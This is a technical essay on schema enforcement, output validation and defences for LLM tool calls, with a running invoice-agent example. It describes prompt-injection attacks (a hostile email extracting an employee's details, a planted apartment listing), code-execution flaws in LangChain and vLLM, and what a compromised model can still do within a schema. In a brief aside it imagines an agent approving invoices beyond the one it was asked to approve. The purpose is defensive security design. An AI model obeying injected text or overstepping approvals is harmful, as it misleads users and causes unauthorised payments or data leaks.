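Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether requiring a fixed format makes a model reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared JSON mode, format instructions in the prompt, and a two-step method in which the model answers in ordinary language and a second call converts the answer into the required format. Stricter formats tended to hurt reasoning, while the two-step method did almost as well as free text. However, JSON mode clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash on a classification task based on medical diagnoses, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

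Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the losses. Geng and colleagues followed Kurt's setup with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which wrote its reasoning in one JSON field and its answer in the next. On school mathematics problems, it got 80.1% right without masking and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the engine. These gains are small, but the results of Tam and colleagues would suggest a loss.

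When a developer switches on structured output, the prompt usually changes along with the decoder. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) examines the effects of these changes separately. Asking for a format in the prompt made every open-weight model tested worse at reasoning and writing, and masking invalid tokens during decoding added little further harm. Recent closed models were mostly unaffected. The open models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely and reformatted afterwards, or thought at length before replying. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise finds that a structured prompt with no effect on a strong model can severely harm a weaker one's performance.

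Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt and the required format the same and changed only the mask. They also offer a proof that, under these conditions, masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the schema permits it. Since no Z is greater than 1, dividing by them can only raise the probability of a valid output or leave it unchanged. The proof assumes that the reasoning before the answer stays the same, and it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. It applies equally to wrong answers in the right format, which can also become more likely.

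Their experiments used models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. Qwen3.5-9B scored 89.6% when it reasoned freely before answering in JSON without masking, and 91.6% with masking. When it had to reason inside the JSON object, it averaged 77%, with large differences between prompts. Qwen3-8B, however, did better when it reasoned inside JSON. Part of the gain from masking came from a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters. Such rules helped by up to 17.4%, and more consistently than enforcing JSON alone. In the invoice agent, a list of permitted vendors would be a rule of this kind.

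*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports much worse results for very small models. Its main experiment collected 15,000 replies from three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. In a separate test, one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to fill in 200 calendar tool calls.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main test: schema-valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
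| Main test: correct answer in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Main test: correct and usable by a program | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Calendar: schema-valid | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Calendar: correct call | 91.5% | 48.0% |

In the main test, most of the apparent loss is correct answers in broken JSON, which a program could not have used anyway. The average also combines mixed results, since both Qwen models got worse while the third model, SmolLM2, improved. The calendar result is more troubling. Of the 104 wrong calls under the enforced schema, 102 had only the duration wrong. When asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model booked 180 minutes, and a calendar program would have accepted the call.

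Masking alone can't explain that drop. All 200 unmasked replies were schema-valid, so a mask that blocked only invalid tokens would have changed almost nothing, and about 91.5% of the calls should have stayed correct. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompt, or a field order or spacing that the engine forced but the schema doesn't require. Ray measured the model, prompt, engine and schema as one system and found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed with the engine. A developer who turns on strict mode can get the same drop in accuracy, whatever its cause, and a count of valid replies would not reveal it.

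Other measurements suggest that enforcement has little effect on accuracy or improves it. Masking raised content accuracy for four of the five small models Chavan tested, and the fifth was already at the maximum. Most of those tasks involved copying or arranging data rather than reasoning, and there were only 14 of them, each run once, so a single task changes a model's accuracy by about seven percentage points. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*'s comparison of commercial models, enforcement changed value accuracy by between -0.7 and +3.3 points.

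There is still a case for improving the prompt instead. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Isn't Usable* that, for small models solving school mathematics problems, constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a basic prompt and was less accurate than automatically optimised prompts. But an optimised prompt doesn't guarantee that the output will match the schema. For a tool call, it seems best to let the model reason in ordinary text first and apply the schema only to the call. Ray tested a version of this in a smaller study of four models and found 40.7% accuracy, against 26.8% when the model had to answer directly in the schema.

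### What a compromised model can still do

If the model is compromised, the attacker in effect chooses every p(t). The decoder computes the set of allowed tokens from the schema and the text so far, so it still sets q(t) to zero for each token outside that set, whatever p(t) is. But the attacker can give any token inside the set a probability of 1, and so can produce any complete output that the decoder's grammar allows.

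OpenAI's launch example is a tool that queries a database. The schema allows one table, `orders`, and seven named columns. A compromised model can't query a customers table or invent a column, but it can still request all seven columns of every order, since the schema doesn't limit which orders the user may see. The filters also accept any string as a value, so the function behind the tool has to treat these strings as untrusted input.

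The schema covers only the arguments of the call. Sanders explained in 2024 that function calling could return ordinary text along with a call, and an attacker can put anything in that text. A caller that displays the text or passes it to another model needs separate rules for doing so. A compromised model can also refuse every request, or keep writing a string without closing it until the reply reaches its length limit.

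An attacker would also look for rules that the engine accepts but doesn't enforce. A cooperative model often follows these rules anyway, so valid output in ordinary use is weak evidence of enforcement. Tests that try to get invalid data past the engine are a better guide to how it would behave under attack, and they found gaps in XGrammar in 38 of 45 categories. A validator in the calling code closes such gaps, so it is worth keeping even when the provider promises that replies will match the schema.

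## Six Python implementations: a validator in the application

Constrained decoding uses only the schema and the text generated so far. A validator in the application runs once the reply is complete and can use anything else the application can access, such as the vendor registry, the accounts and the clock, so it can enforce rules that no schema can express. It also works with any model, including one whose provider offers no enforcement.

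### From parsing to a decision

Suppose the company adds an invoice number, a net amount and a tax amount to the arguments of `approve_invoice`. A thorough validator then makes five checks on each reply in order, stopping at the first failure.

| Check | Rule for the invoice agent | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The reply is one complete JSON object | The text breaks off after `"amount_usd": 48` |
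| Types | The amount is a number | The amount is `"about 4,800"` |
| Ranges | The amount is from 0 to 50,000 | The amount is 1,200,000 |
| Fields against each other | Net amount plus tax equals the amount | Net 4,000, tax 800, amount 48,000 |
| Stored state | The registry lists the vendor, the company owes the sum, and nobody has paid this invoice yet | A second approval of an invoice that the company paid last week |

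The order matters because code can't compare an amount with a limit until it has confirmed that the amount is a number. Two calls that arrive together could both pass the last check before either payment is recorded, so that check and the payment belong in one database transaction.

A validator that stores state can also stop a compromised model from splitting 1,200,000 dollars into 24 approvals. It keeps a running total of the day's approvals and refuses any call that would take the total past a second, daily limit.

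The caller runs the function if the reply passes every check. If it fails, the caller can ask the model again or refuse, and the better choice depends on which check failed. A retry suits a broken bracket or a missing field, as in Verma's study. The caller should refuse a call with an amount above the limit, because an error message that names the limit could lead the model to write 50,000 instead.

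The same approach works for other tools. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) sketches a validator for a model that writes database queries. The validator rejects anything but a single read-only query, then uses a fresh copy of the database to check that the query compiles against the real tables. Both rules take a few lines of code, but a schema that describes the query as a string can't express either of them.

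### Converted types and ignored fields

Pydantic, the Python library in Verma's study, handles parsing, types and ranges, and lets developers add their own code for the remaining checks. By default it converts a value to the declared type where it can. Pydantic's *Strict Mode* explains that this is useful for URL parameters and environment variables, which arrive as strings. When a language model produces the value, conversion can turn a mistake into a plausible value without raising an error. The table gives examples based on Pydantic's *Conversion Table*.

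| The model writes | Declared type | Default mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"4800"` | Number | 4800 | Error |
| `true` | Number | 1 | Error |
| `"yes"` | True or false | True | Error |
| `0` | Date | 1 January 1970 | Error |
| `"2026-10-07"` | Date | 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

Converting `"4800"` to a number is harmless and saves a retry, but the other conversions are riskier. If a model doesn't have an invoice's due date and writes 0, Pydantic reads the number as time elapsed since the start of 1970 and sets the due date to January 1 of that year. If the model writes `true` as the amount, Pydantic converts it to 1, and the call approves a payment of one dollar.

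Pydantic converts a value before it checks the range, so the string `"1200000"` becomes a number and still fails the limit. It is dangerous for the caller to validate the reply and then pass the original arguments to the payment function, because two pieces of code may then interpret the same text differently. The caller should pass on only the object that Pydantic returns.

Pydantic also ignores fields it doesn't recognise. Suppose the invoice is in euros and the model adds a field to record this:

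```json
{"vendor": "Acme", "amount_usd": 4800, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The model's output includes the currency, but Pydantic drops it, and the company pays 4,800 dollars. A misnamed optional field can cause a similar error. If the contract has an optional `discount_usd` with a default of 0 and the model writes `discount`, the caller pays the full price. An attacker could also exploit an unknown field such as `"skip_review": true` if the caller passes the original arguments to a function that acts on it.

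Developers can turn off both behaviours. Pydantic's *Configuration* lists the settings, which for the original two-field call look like this:

```python
class Approval(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(
        strict=True,          # do not convert types
        extra="forbid",       # reject unknown fields
        allow_inf_nan=False,  # reject infinity and "not a number"
    )
    vendor: str
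    amount_usd: float = Field(ge=0, le=50000)
```

The third setting deals with a lesser-known default, which allows infinity and the special value NaN ("not a number") in numeric fields. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a later check that rejects amounts above 50,000 would let NaN through.

Strict mode has some exceptions. JSON has no date type, so Pydantic still accepts dates as strings when it reads JSON, including strings that contain a timestamp. If the caller has already parsed the JSON into Python objects, Pydantic rejects the same date string in strict mode, which may tempt a developer to turn strict mode off. A single field can also override the setting for the whole object.

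Pydantic normally checks an object only when the program creates it. If later code changes `amount_usd` to 1,200,000, Pydantic doesn't check the new value against the limit unless the developer sets `validate_assignment=True`.

### One model connected in six ways

Most developers use a framework to pass the schema to the model, validate the reply and handle retries. Shapiro and colleagues tested five such frameworks and a version that used only the provider's software development kit (SDK), its basic library for calling the model.

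All six versions used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, with the same schemas and the same cap on calls to the model. They performed five business tasks on synthetic data: extracting fields from invoices and complaints, writing database queries, summarising reports, answering questions about a company policy, and deciding how to handle a support request. There were 100 extraction cases and 50 for each of the other tasks. Each version ran every case three times, for a total of 5,400 results across the six versions.

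The test program rechecked every returned object against the shared schema, whatever the framework had reported. The recheck matters because a framework's "success" may mean only that the call to the provider finished. A separate scorer for each task then compared the content with the known answer. For the database task, the scorer ran the model's query and the reference query on separate copies of the database and compared the results.

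| Version | How it obtained typed output | Schema-valid | Mean score | Mean score when valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PydanticAI | An agent with a Pydantic output type | 100.0% | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| LangGraph | A model call inside a small retry loop | 100.0% | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| DSPy | A typed description of inputs and outputs | 99.8% | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| Plain SDK | OpenAI's schema mode, then Pydantic | 38.8% | 0.367 | 0.946 |
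| Agno | An agent with a Pydantic schema | 38.8% | 0.365 | 0.941 |
| CrewAI | One agent with one task and a Pydantic schema | 32.8% | 0.308 | 0.939 |

The last column, which isn't in the study, is the mean score divided by the share of valid results. This calculation assumes that an invalid result scores zero. The published figures fit that assumption, since CrewAI produced no valid results on the support task and scored exactly zero there.

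Shapiro and colleagues attribute the gap in the table to particular configurations and package versions rather than to the features of each library, although the table at first seems to show that the choice of framework determines whether a schema works at all. They still treat the gap as evidence that the ways of connecting a model to a schema are not interchangeable, but there are good reasons to doubt even this weaker claim.

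### A suspicious one third

The plain SDK's validity rate was 33.3% on extraction, database queries and support requests, 35.3% on policy questions and 64.0% on summaries. Each case ran three times, so the rate would be one third if one repetition of each case worked and the other two failed. The SDK produced 100 valid extractions in 300 runs and 50 valid queries in 150 runs. Agno's rates were almost the same on every task, and CrewAI's were too, except on support requests.

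Ordinary model errors are unlikely to have produced this pattern, because invoices and database queries differ in difficulty and should have different error rates. An incompatible schema doesn't explain it either, because it would fail in every repetition. CrewAI's zero on support requests looks more like the result of an incompatible schema.

The SDK version also seems to have done the work as well as the others when its replies were valid, with no sign of a weaker connection to the model. Its valid extractions scored about 0.92 on average, the same as PydanticAI's. For valid queries, the SDK version averaged 0.88 and PydanticAI 0.87.

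Shapiro and colleagues do not explain the one-third pattern. They state that failed calls stay in the denominator, so a rate limit or a dropped connection counts as an invalid result. They classify such faults separately from schema errors, but the published results don't break failures down by category. The public code repository doesn't contain the raw results, so readers can't check whether these faults contributed to the pattern.

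A temporary outage is a possible cause but not a complete explanation. The test plan called for mixing the order of the six versions, so an outage should have affected PydanticAI and LangGraph too, unless they recovered from it better.

A smaller experiment in the same study gives more reason for doubt. It ran five cases of each task once, for a total of 25 runs per version. The plain SDK produced valid output in every run, with one call per run and a mean score of 0.926. DSPy and Agno produced valid output in 80% of runs, and CrewAI in 60%. DSPy did worse than the SDK here, though it had done far better in the main test. With only 25 runs, 80% could mean that a single task failed every time. Allowing retries raised the number of calls for the three weaker versions but not their validity rates.

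The SDK version also combined OpenAI's schema mode with a Pydantic check. Geng and colleagues found that OpenAI's output was almost always valid for the schemas its service accepted, so a rate of 38.8% would be a striking exception. It therefore seems unwise to choose a framework based on this comparison. It is safer to conclude that a simple schema and a validator can work together reliably, since all 900 results from PydanticAI and all 900 from LangGraph passed an independent check.

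Shapiro and colleagues also tested what extra rules add when the format is already reliable. They ran PydanticAI with and without task-specific validators on 15 cases repeated three times. All replies were schema-valid either way. The mean score rose from 0.966 to 0.973 on policy questions and from 0.920 to 0.933 on support requests, and stayed at 0.867 on database queries. These gains are small, but no one was attacking the model, and a rule that blocks queries which delete data only matters when the model writes such a query.

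### Valid replies with wrong values

The doubts about the framework comparison don't affect another result of the same study. Of the 3,691 replies that passed the schema check, the scorers flagged 1,290 (35%) because their content scored below 0.99 out of 1.

| Task | Schema-valid | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extraction | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
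| Support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summaries | 737 | 9 | 1% |

These are candidate errors that no person has reviewed yet. The threshold is strict enough that one wrong field flags an otherwise correct invoice, and the average valid extraction still scored about 0.91. The differences between tasks also depend on the scorers. Comparing two sets of query results is easy for a program, but deciding whether a policy supports an answer is much harder, so the 61% may include many acceptable replies.

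*The Structured Output Benchmark* is a larger test, covering 21 models. Each item has a text, a question, a schema and a reference answer that people wrote or corrected. The text may be a set of encyclopedia paragraphs, the contents of a scanned page or a meeting transcript. Every model receives plain text, so its ability to read images or understand speech doesn't matter. The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of values that exactly match the reference. A reply that fails the schema scores zero.

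Across all items, every model passed the schema check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, 99.3%, and a value accuracy of 79.8%. On the encyclopedia items, it followed the schema in 99.97% of cases and got the whole object right in 48.6%.

The gap depends heavily on the source material. The next table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each kind of text.

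| Source | Items | Best model | Schema passed | Values correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia paragraphs | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Scanned pages | 209 | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

The transcripts average about 7,400 tokens, much longer than the other texts, and the relevant facts are scattered through conversation. In one meeting the participants said their target market was aged 15 to 35, but a model returned 25 to 35. Both answers are strings of a reasonable length, so both would pass a schema check.

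Exact matching understates the models' accuracy. It rejects "First of December" when the reference has "December 1st", and it penalizes a correct list in a different order. On the benchmark's softer measure, which gives credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scores 86.9% instead of 79.8%. About 3% of the encyclopedia references may themselves contain errors. JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, also ranks its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth. Most models ran with reasoning switched off, and newer ones may well do better on values. Still, the benchmark leaves little doubt that pass rates are a poor guide to accuracy.

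Enforcing the schema at the provider did not close the gap. In the comparison of three commercial models on the meeting transcripts, mentioned earlier, value accuracy changed slightly, mostly because the number of replies that passed changed. Dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash both with and without enforcement. For the other two models, enforcement changes the result by less than one percentage point.

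### Correct calls that don't help

A tool call can also be well formed and factually accurate but useless for the task. Sigdel and Baral (2026) counted such calls separately in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*. Their agent had to diagnose faults in a small software system by searching logs, reading configuration files and running tests, in at most 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

The model received the tool descriptions in one of three forms: prose, JSON Schemas, or JSON Schemas with detailed error messages after each invalid call. All the descriptions were generated from the same contract, so the prose contained the same rules as the schemas. A validator checked the calls in every condition, so the experiment tests the schema as text that the model reads, with enforcement held constant.

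| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the contract | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run, such as a missing file | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schemas reduced format errors by about a third, but calls that didn't advance the task more than tripled. The schemas may have exposed poor choices rather than caused them, because a call that breaks the contract can't also count as valid but unhelpful. The total for all three kinds of wasted call barely changed, at 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas.

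The pilot tested one very small model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on eight tasks. The model solved none of them under any condition, so the results can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work. The figures in the last two columns are identical, possibly because this model couldn't use detailed errors, so they don't show that such errors are useless in general. A more capable model would presumably make fewer mistakes of every kind.

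### Which rules a validator can check

A validator can enforce a rule only if it has the information the rule refers to. A schema has only the values in the call, while application code can also use the company's records. No check of the call alone can show whether the model copied a value correctly, because that requires comparing the value with the original document.

| Rule for the invoice agent | What can check it |
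|---|---|
| The amount is a number from 0 to 50,000 | Schema |
| The call has no fields beyond the permitted ones | Schema |
| The currency is one of a fixed list | Schema |
| The invoice number has the right pattern | Schema |
| Net amount plus tax equals the total | Code |
| The due date is later than the invoice date | Code |
| The vendor is in the company's registry | Code, with the registry |
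| The company owes the vendor at least this much | Code, with the accounts |
| Nobody has already paid the invoice | Code, with the payment history |
| The amount is the total printed on the invoice | A check that has the invoice |
| The model left out none of the invoice's lines | A check that has the invoice |
| The stated reason for approval reflects what the invoice contains | A check that has the invoice, and usually a person |

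The rules in the middle of the table can catch some copying errors indirectly, such as the 48,000 written for 4,800. But if the company owes Acme for two invoices and the model confuses their amounts, every check without access to the invoices may pass.

Giving the validator the invoice is of limited help. Code can search the text for "4,800" and refuse the call if the figure isn't there, but it can't easily tell whether the figure is the total, a subtotal or last month's balance. That requires reading the invoice, which is the task the company gave the model. A match also doesn't show that the invoice is genuine, since an attacker who forges one can print any amount on it.

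The rules based on company records are therefore the most useful against a compromised model. Such a model can pass every schema check and make the net amount and the tax add up, but it can't add a vendor to the registry or create a debt in the accounts unless it has another tool that writes to them. It can still make any payment that the company owes, and write whatever it likes in a free-text field such as the reason for approval.

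## LangChain's calculator: model output run as code

A free-text field can hold anything, including a program. This is most dangerous when the caller runs the text as code, as LangChain's `LLMMathChain` did until 2023 to answer arithmetic questions. An attacker who could steer the model could take over the machine running the component.

### What the caller checked

Early language models were unreliable at arithmetic with large numbers, so LangChain had the model write a short program for Python to run. The prompt, which appears in LangChain's *Description of LLM Math*, begins "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math." It then gives the model two formats, Python code inside a code fence for hard problems and "Answer:" followed by the result for easy ones. The worked example is 37593 times 67, and its one line of code prints the product.

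An early version of LangChain's code handled the reply roughly like this:

```python
if reply.startswith(PYTHON_FENCE):
    code = reply[9:-4]         # remove the fence
    output = run_python(code)
    answer = "Answer: " + output
elif reply.startswith("Answer:"):
    answer = reply
else:
    raise ValueError("unknown format from LLM")
```

The caller enforces only how a reply starts, rejecting any that starts in neither of the two permitted ways. If the reply starts with the code fence, everything inside the fence goes to a Python interpreter that can do whatever the application can do. The prompt specified "Code that prints what you need to know" without restricting the code to arithmetic, so that limit was a convention LangChain hadn't written down. The component also used Pydantic to reject unknown fields, but only in the developer's settings.

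An attacker who could influence the question could therefore try to make the model write a different program. The attacker didn't always need access to the chat. One of LangChain's example agents had both a search engine and this calculator, so text from a web page could end up in a question for the calculator.

MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, because an attacker could exploit it over a network without an account or any action by the user. CISA's assessment of February 2025 lists no known exploitation.

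### A calculator that only calculates

An early attempt at a fix replaced Python's `exec` function, which runs a whole program, with `eval`, which computes the value of a single expression. This stopped some of the attacks in the original bug report, but a single expression can still call a function that runs a system command. The security firm Include Security called the fix "almost as bad as the initial problem" in Consumer Reports' *Who’s Verifying the Verifier*, which describes the firm's review for the consumer organisation.

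LangChain then replaced the interpreter with NumExpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. In a note stored with LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*, the developer explained that "for a calculator tool, only mathematical expressions should be permitted." The new version got the same score as the old one on a small set of mathematics questions, so being able to run other Python code had apparently not helped there. LangChain also changed the prompt to ask for an expression that NumExpr can run, according to a copy in Supermodel Tools' *prompt.py*.

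NumExpr itself passed its input to `eval`, so the repair only looked like structural enforcement. In September 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) listed a second flaw, which let an attacker run code in LangChain 0.0.245 through the NumExpr function that the repair depended on. LangChain's code gives NumExpr only two named constants, pi and e, and an empty set of global names. That restricts the variables in an expression but doesn't limit the evaluator to arithmetic.

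NumExpr's developers responded in version 2.8.5 with a filter that runs before `eval`. According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, they added it because many projects seemed to be using the library to parse user input. The filter rejects colons, semicolons, double underscores and nearly all access to an object's attributes. It also rejected some legitimate input, including certain numbers in scientific notation, and the developers loosened it in the next two releases. Since version 2.8.6, users can turn it off with an environment variable.

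A filter of this kind has to anticipate every dangerous expression. It is safer to define what the calculator accepts and refuse everything else. A minimal definition might be:

```text
expression = number
           | expression operator expression
           | "(" expression ")"
operator   = "+" | "-" | "*" | "/"
```

The program parses the text by these rules and does each operation with its own code, without calling `eval`. No rule covers opening a file or contacting a server, so no reply can make the calculator do either. The table compares what a fully compromised model could cause under each design.

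| What the model could cause | Python interpreter | NumExpr before the filter | Evaluator limited to arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of files and passwords, changes to data, attacks on other machines | Yes | Yes, with a specially constructed expression | No |
| A calculation so large that it ties up the processor | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a size or time limit |
| A false answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

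NumExpr with the filter on falls between the last two columns, and how close it is to the last column depends on whether the filter has gaps.

The false answers are partly due to LangChain's code. In the version that uses NumExpr, a reply that starts with "Answer:" still skips the evaluator, as it did in the original. The newer code is also more lenient, because if a reply doesn't begin with a fenced expression but contains "Answer:" anywhere, the caller takes whatever follows the last occurrence. A compromised model can use this to return a false total for an invoice, or a paragraph of instructions for the next model. The caller could block such instructions by requiring an expression every time and returning only the number that its own code computes, but the model could still cause a false total by supplying the wrong expression.

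LangChain has since deprecated the component. LangChain's *LLMMathChain* advises developers to build an agent with a calculator tool instead. In one example of such a tool in LangChain's code, the model fills in a single string argument, `expression`. A schema check would accept a Python program as readily as `551368 / 82`, so the evaluator still has to restrict the input to arithmetic.

### When the task needs real code

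The calculator was easy to restrict because arithmetic needs only a small part of Python. Consumer Reports was testing a LangChain component that was harder to restrict because it answered questions about product ratings by writing and running Python code to search the data. The component's cleaning function removed spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around the code but didn't restrict what the code could do.

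Vulnerability databases advised users to upgrade to version 0.0.325 or later, which suggested that the problem was fixed. Include Security found that LangChain had only moved the component into an experimental directory, where the published attack still worked. Consumer Reports then reconsidered whether it needed a code interpreter and began testing alternatives.

An application that needs to run model output as code can do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists sandboxing among the protections for its coding tool, Codex. A sandbox limits the damage a program can do, but it doesn't ensure that the program does what the user wanted. If the sandbox contains customer data and has an open network connection, a compromised model can still send the data out.

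### Code execution in a tool-call parser

In 2025, a similar flaw turned up in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on one's own servers. Models write tool calls in different text formats, and vLLM has parsers that convert them into arguments. The parser for the Qwen3-Coder model used each argument's type to convert it. If the tool's definition gave no type, or one it didn't recognise, the parser passed the model's text to `eval` to work out the value.

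Anyone with access to the server could run code on it by getting the model to put that code into an argument, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), which rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. The flaw affected only servers where the operator had enabled tool calling and selected this parser. CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw* lists version 0.10.1.1 as the fix.

Unlike LangChain's calculator, this parser had no reason to run code. It only had to turn text such as `[1, 2]` into a list, which a JSON parser or Python's `ast.literal_eval` can do without executing anything. `ast.literal_eval` accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. The parser could also have rejected any argument without a recognised type.

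The flaw was worse because the code ran while vLLM was still parsing the reply, before the caller had received the tool call. A validator in the caller could have refused a call with the wrong tool name or an amount over the limit, but only after the attacker's code had run.

Microsoft (2026) found a flaw of this kind in its own agent framework, Semantic Kernel, where a single prompt could start a program on the machine running the agent. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists version 1.39.4 of the Python package as the fix.

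OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, covers this general class of error in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate its responses before they reach backend functions. Its examples include model output passed to `exec` or `eval`, or used in a database query, file path, web page or email template. Web developers have long had defences for most of these. For instance, a program can send a database the query and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. The same defences work on model output if the developer treats it as untrusted, even when the user is an honest employee.

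### Why a lower failure rate is not a bound

LangChain could have kept the Python interpreter and tried to improve the model's behaviour. A better prompt would have told the model to write only arithmetic, and further training could have taught it to ignore instructions in the question. These changes would probably have reduced the number of harmful programs, but they would not have limited what such a program could do.

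OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring but contained instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. That figure is for one attack and one request, so it isn't ChatGPT's general failure rate and may not apply to newer models.

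Suppose that better training reduces the success rate of an attack to 1%. If p is the chance that one try succeeds and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

```text
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, all the tries fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
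|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Sending another email takes an attacker almost no effort. To keep the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries below 1%, the success rate per try would have to be at most about 0.001%. With the original calculator, a single success could be enough, because the attacker's program could immediately copy the application's passwords.

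Real attempts aren't fully independent. If a model reliably recognises a particular email as an attack, sending it 100 times won't help the attacker, so the true probability is lower than the formula gives. But an attacker can also change the wording after each failure and keep whatever works best, which raises the probability. A success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks doesn't account for this adaptation.

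Testing can't easily show that the attack success rate is low enough, either. If a developer tries 300 attacks and all of them fail, the true rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass the test roughly 5% of the time. Even this estimate holds only if real attacks resemble the ones in the test. The developer would also have to repeat the test after every model upgrade.

Models can also depart from their instructions when nobody is attacking them. For example, an agent asked to approve one overdue invoice might also approve the vendor's other invoices.

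### Rules that no type can express

Trained resistance still has some use. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knows about fail because safety training causes the model to refuse. The company can't count attacks it never noticed, but the claim is plausible, and some tasks have few other defenses.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to research apartments. An attacker hides instructions in a listing, and the agent recommends that apartment even though another would suit the user better. The apartment exists and the rent is correct, so the recommendation would pass any schema and any check against the listings. A validator can't enforce a rule to recommend the best apartment for this user, because applying it requires the same judgment the user asked the agent to make.

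A second program that screens incoming text for attacks doesn't solve this. OpenAI says such filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. OpenAI also calls training models to resist these attacks a "hard, open problem", and it supplements training with monitoring, sandboxes and asking the user for confirmation.

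Even when code enforces part of a rule, training the model can reduce the losses that the code still allows. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds, while a separate system caps the amount. If the cap is $50 per claim and the company receives 1,000 fraudulent claims, it can lose at most $50,000, however badly the model behaves. The company loses $25,000 if the model approves half of those claims and $500 if it approves 1%.

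## Three agents that pass on only numbers and fixed choices

A cap on refunds limits how much a deceived model can pay out, but the attacker's text still reaches the model that issues refunds. A developer can also split the agent into two models, one that reads the untrusted text and one that decides what to do without seeing it. The developer must then decide what the first model may pass to the second.

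### A reader and an actor

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed such a split for an assistant with access to a user's email and other private data. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer assumes it may turn hostile at any moment. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between the two models and runs the tool calls.

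Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email from the controller, which fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the reply as `$VAR2` and reports only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model never sees the email's text. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, it reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

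The pattern doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the user. In one of Willison's examples, the hostile text makes the assistant display encoded private data and ask the user to paste it into a website. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", partly because it makes an assistant much harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. Google DeepMind later pointed out a flaw in the pattern and addressed it with a design called CaMeL.

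The split also prevents the privileged model from making decisions that depend on what an email says, though it can still move the email around. If the sender offers to meet on Tuesday or Thursday, for example, the privileged model would need access to those days to choose one. Willison did allow the quarantined model to sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, as long as the controller checks that the output is exactly one of them before passing it on.

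### Which values may cross

In September 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this exception into a general method called type-directed privilege separation. The quarantined model may pass on integers, floats (numbers with a decimal point), booleans (true or false) and enums (one choice from a fixed list), as well as lists and objects built from these. The researchers call the data it passes on a "handoff", and the developer writes a schema for each task. Free text can still be passed in a variable like `$VAR2`, which the privileged model can put somewhere but not read.

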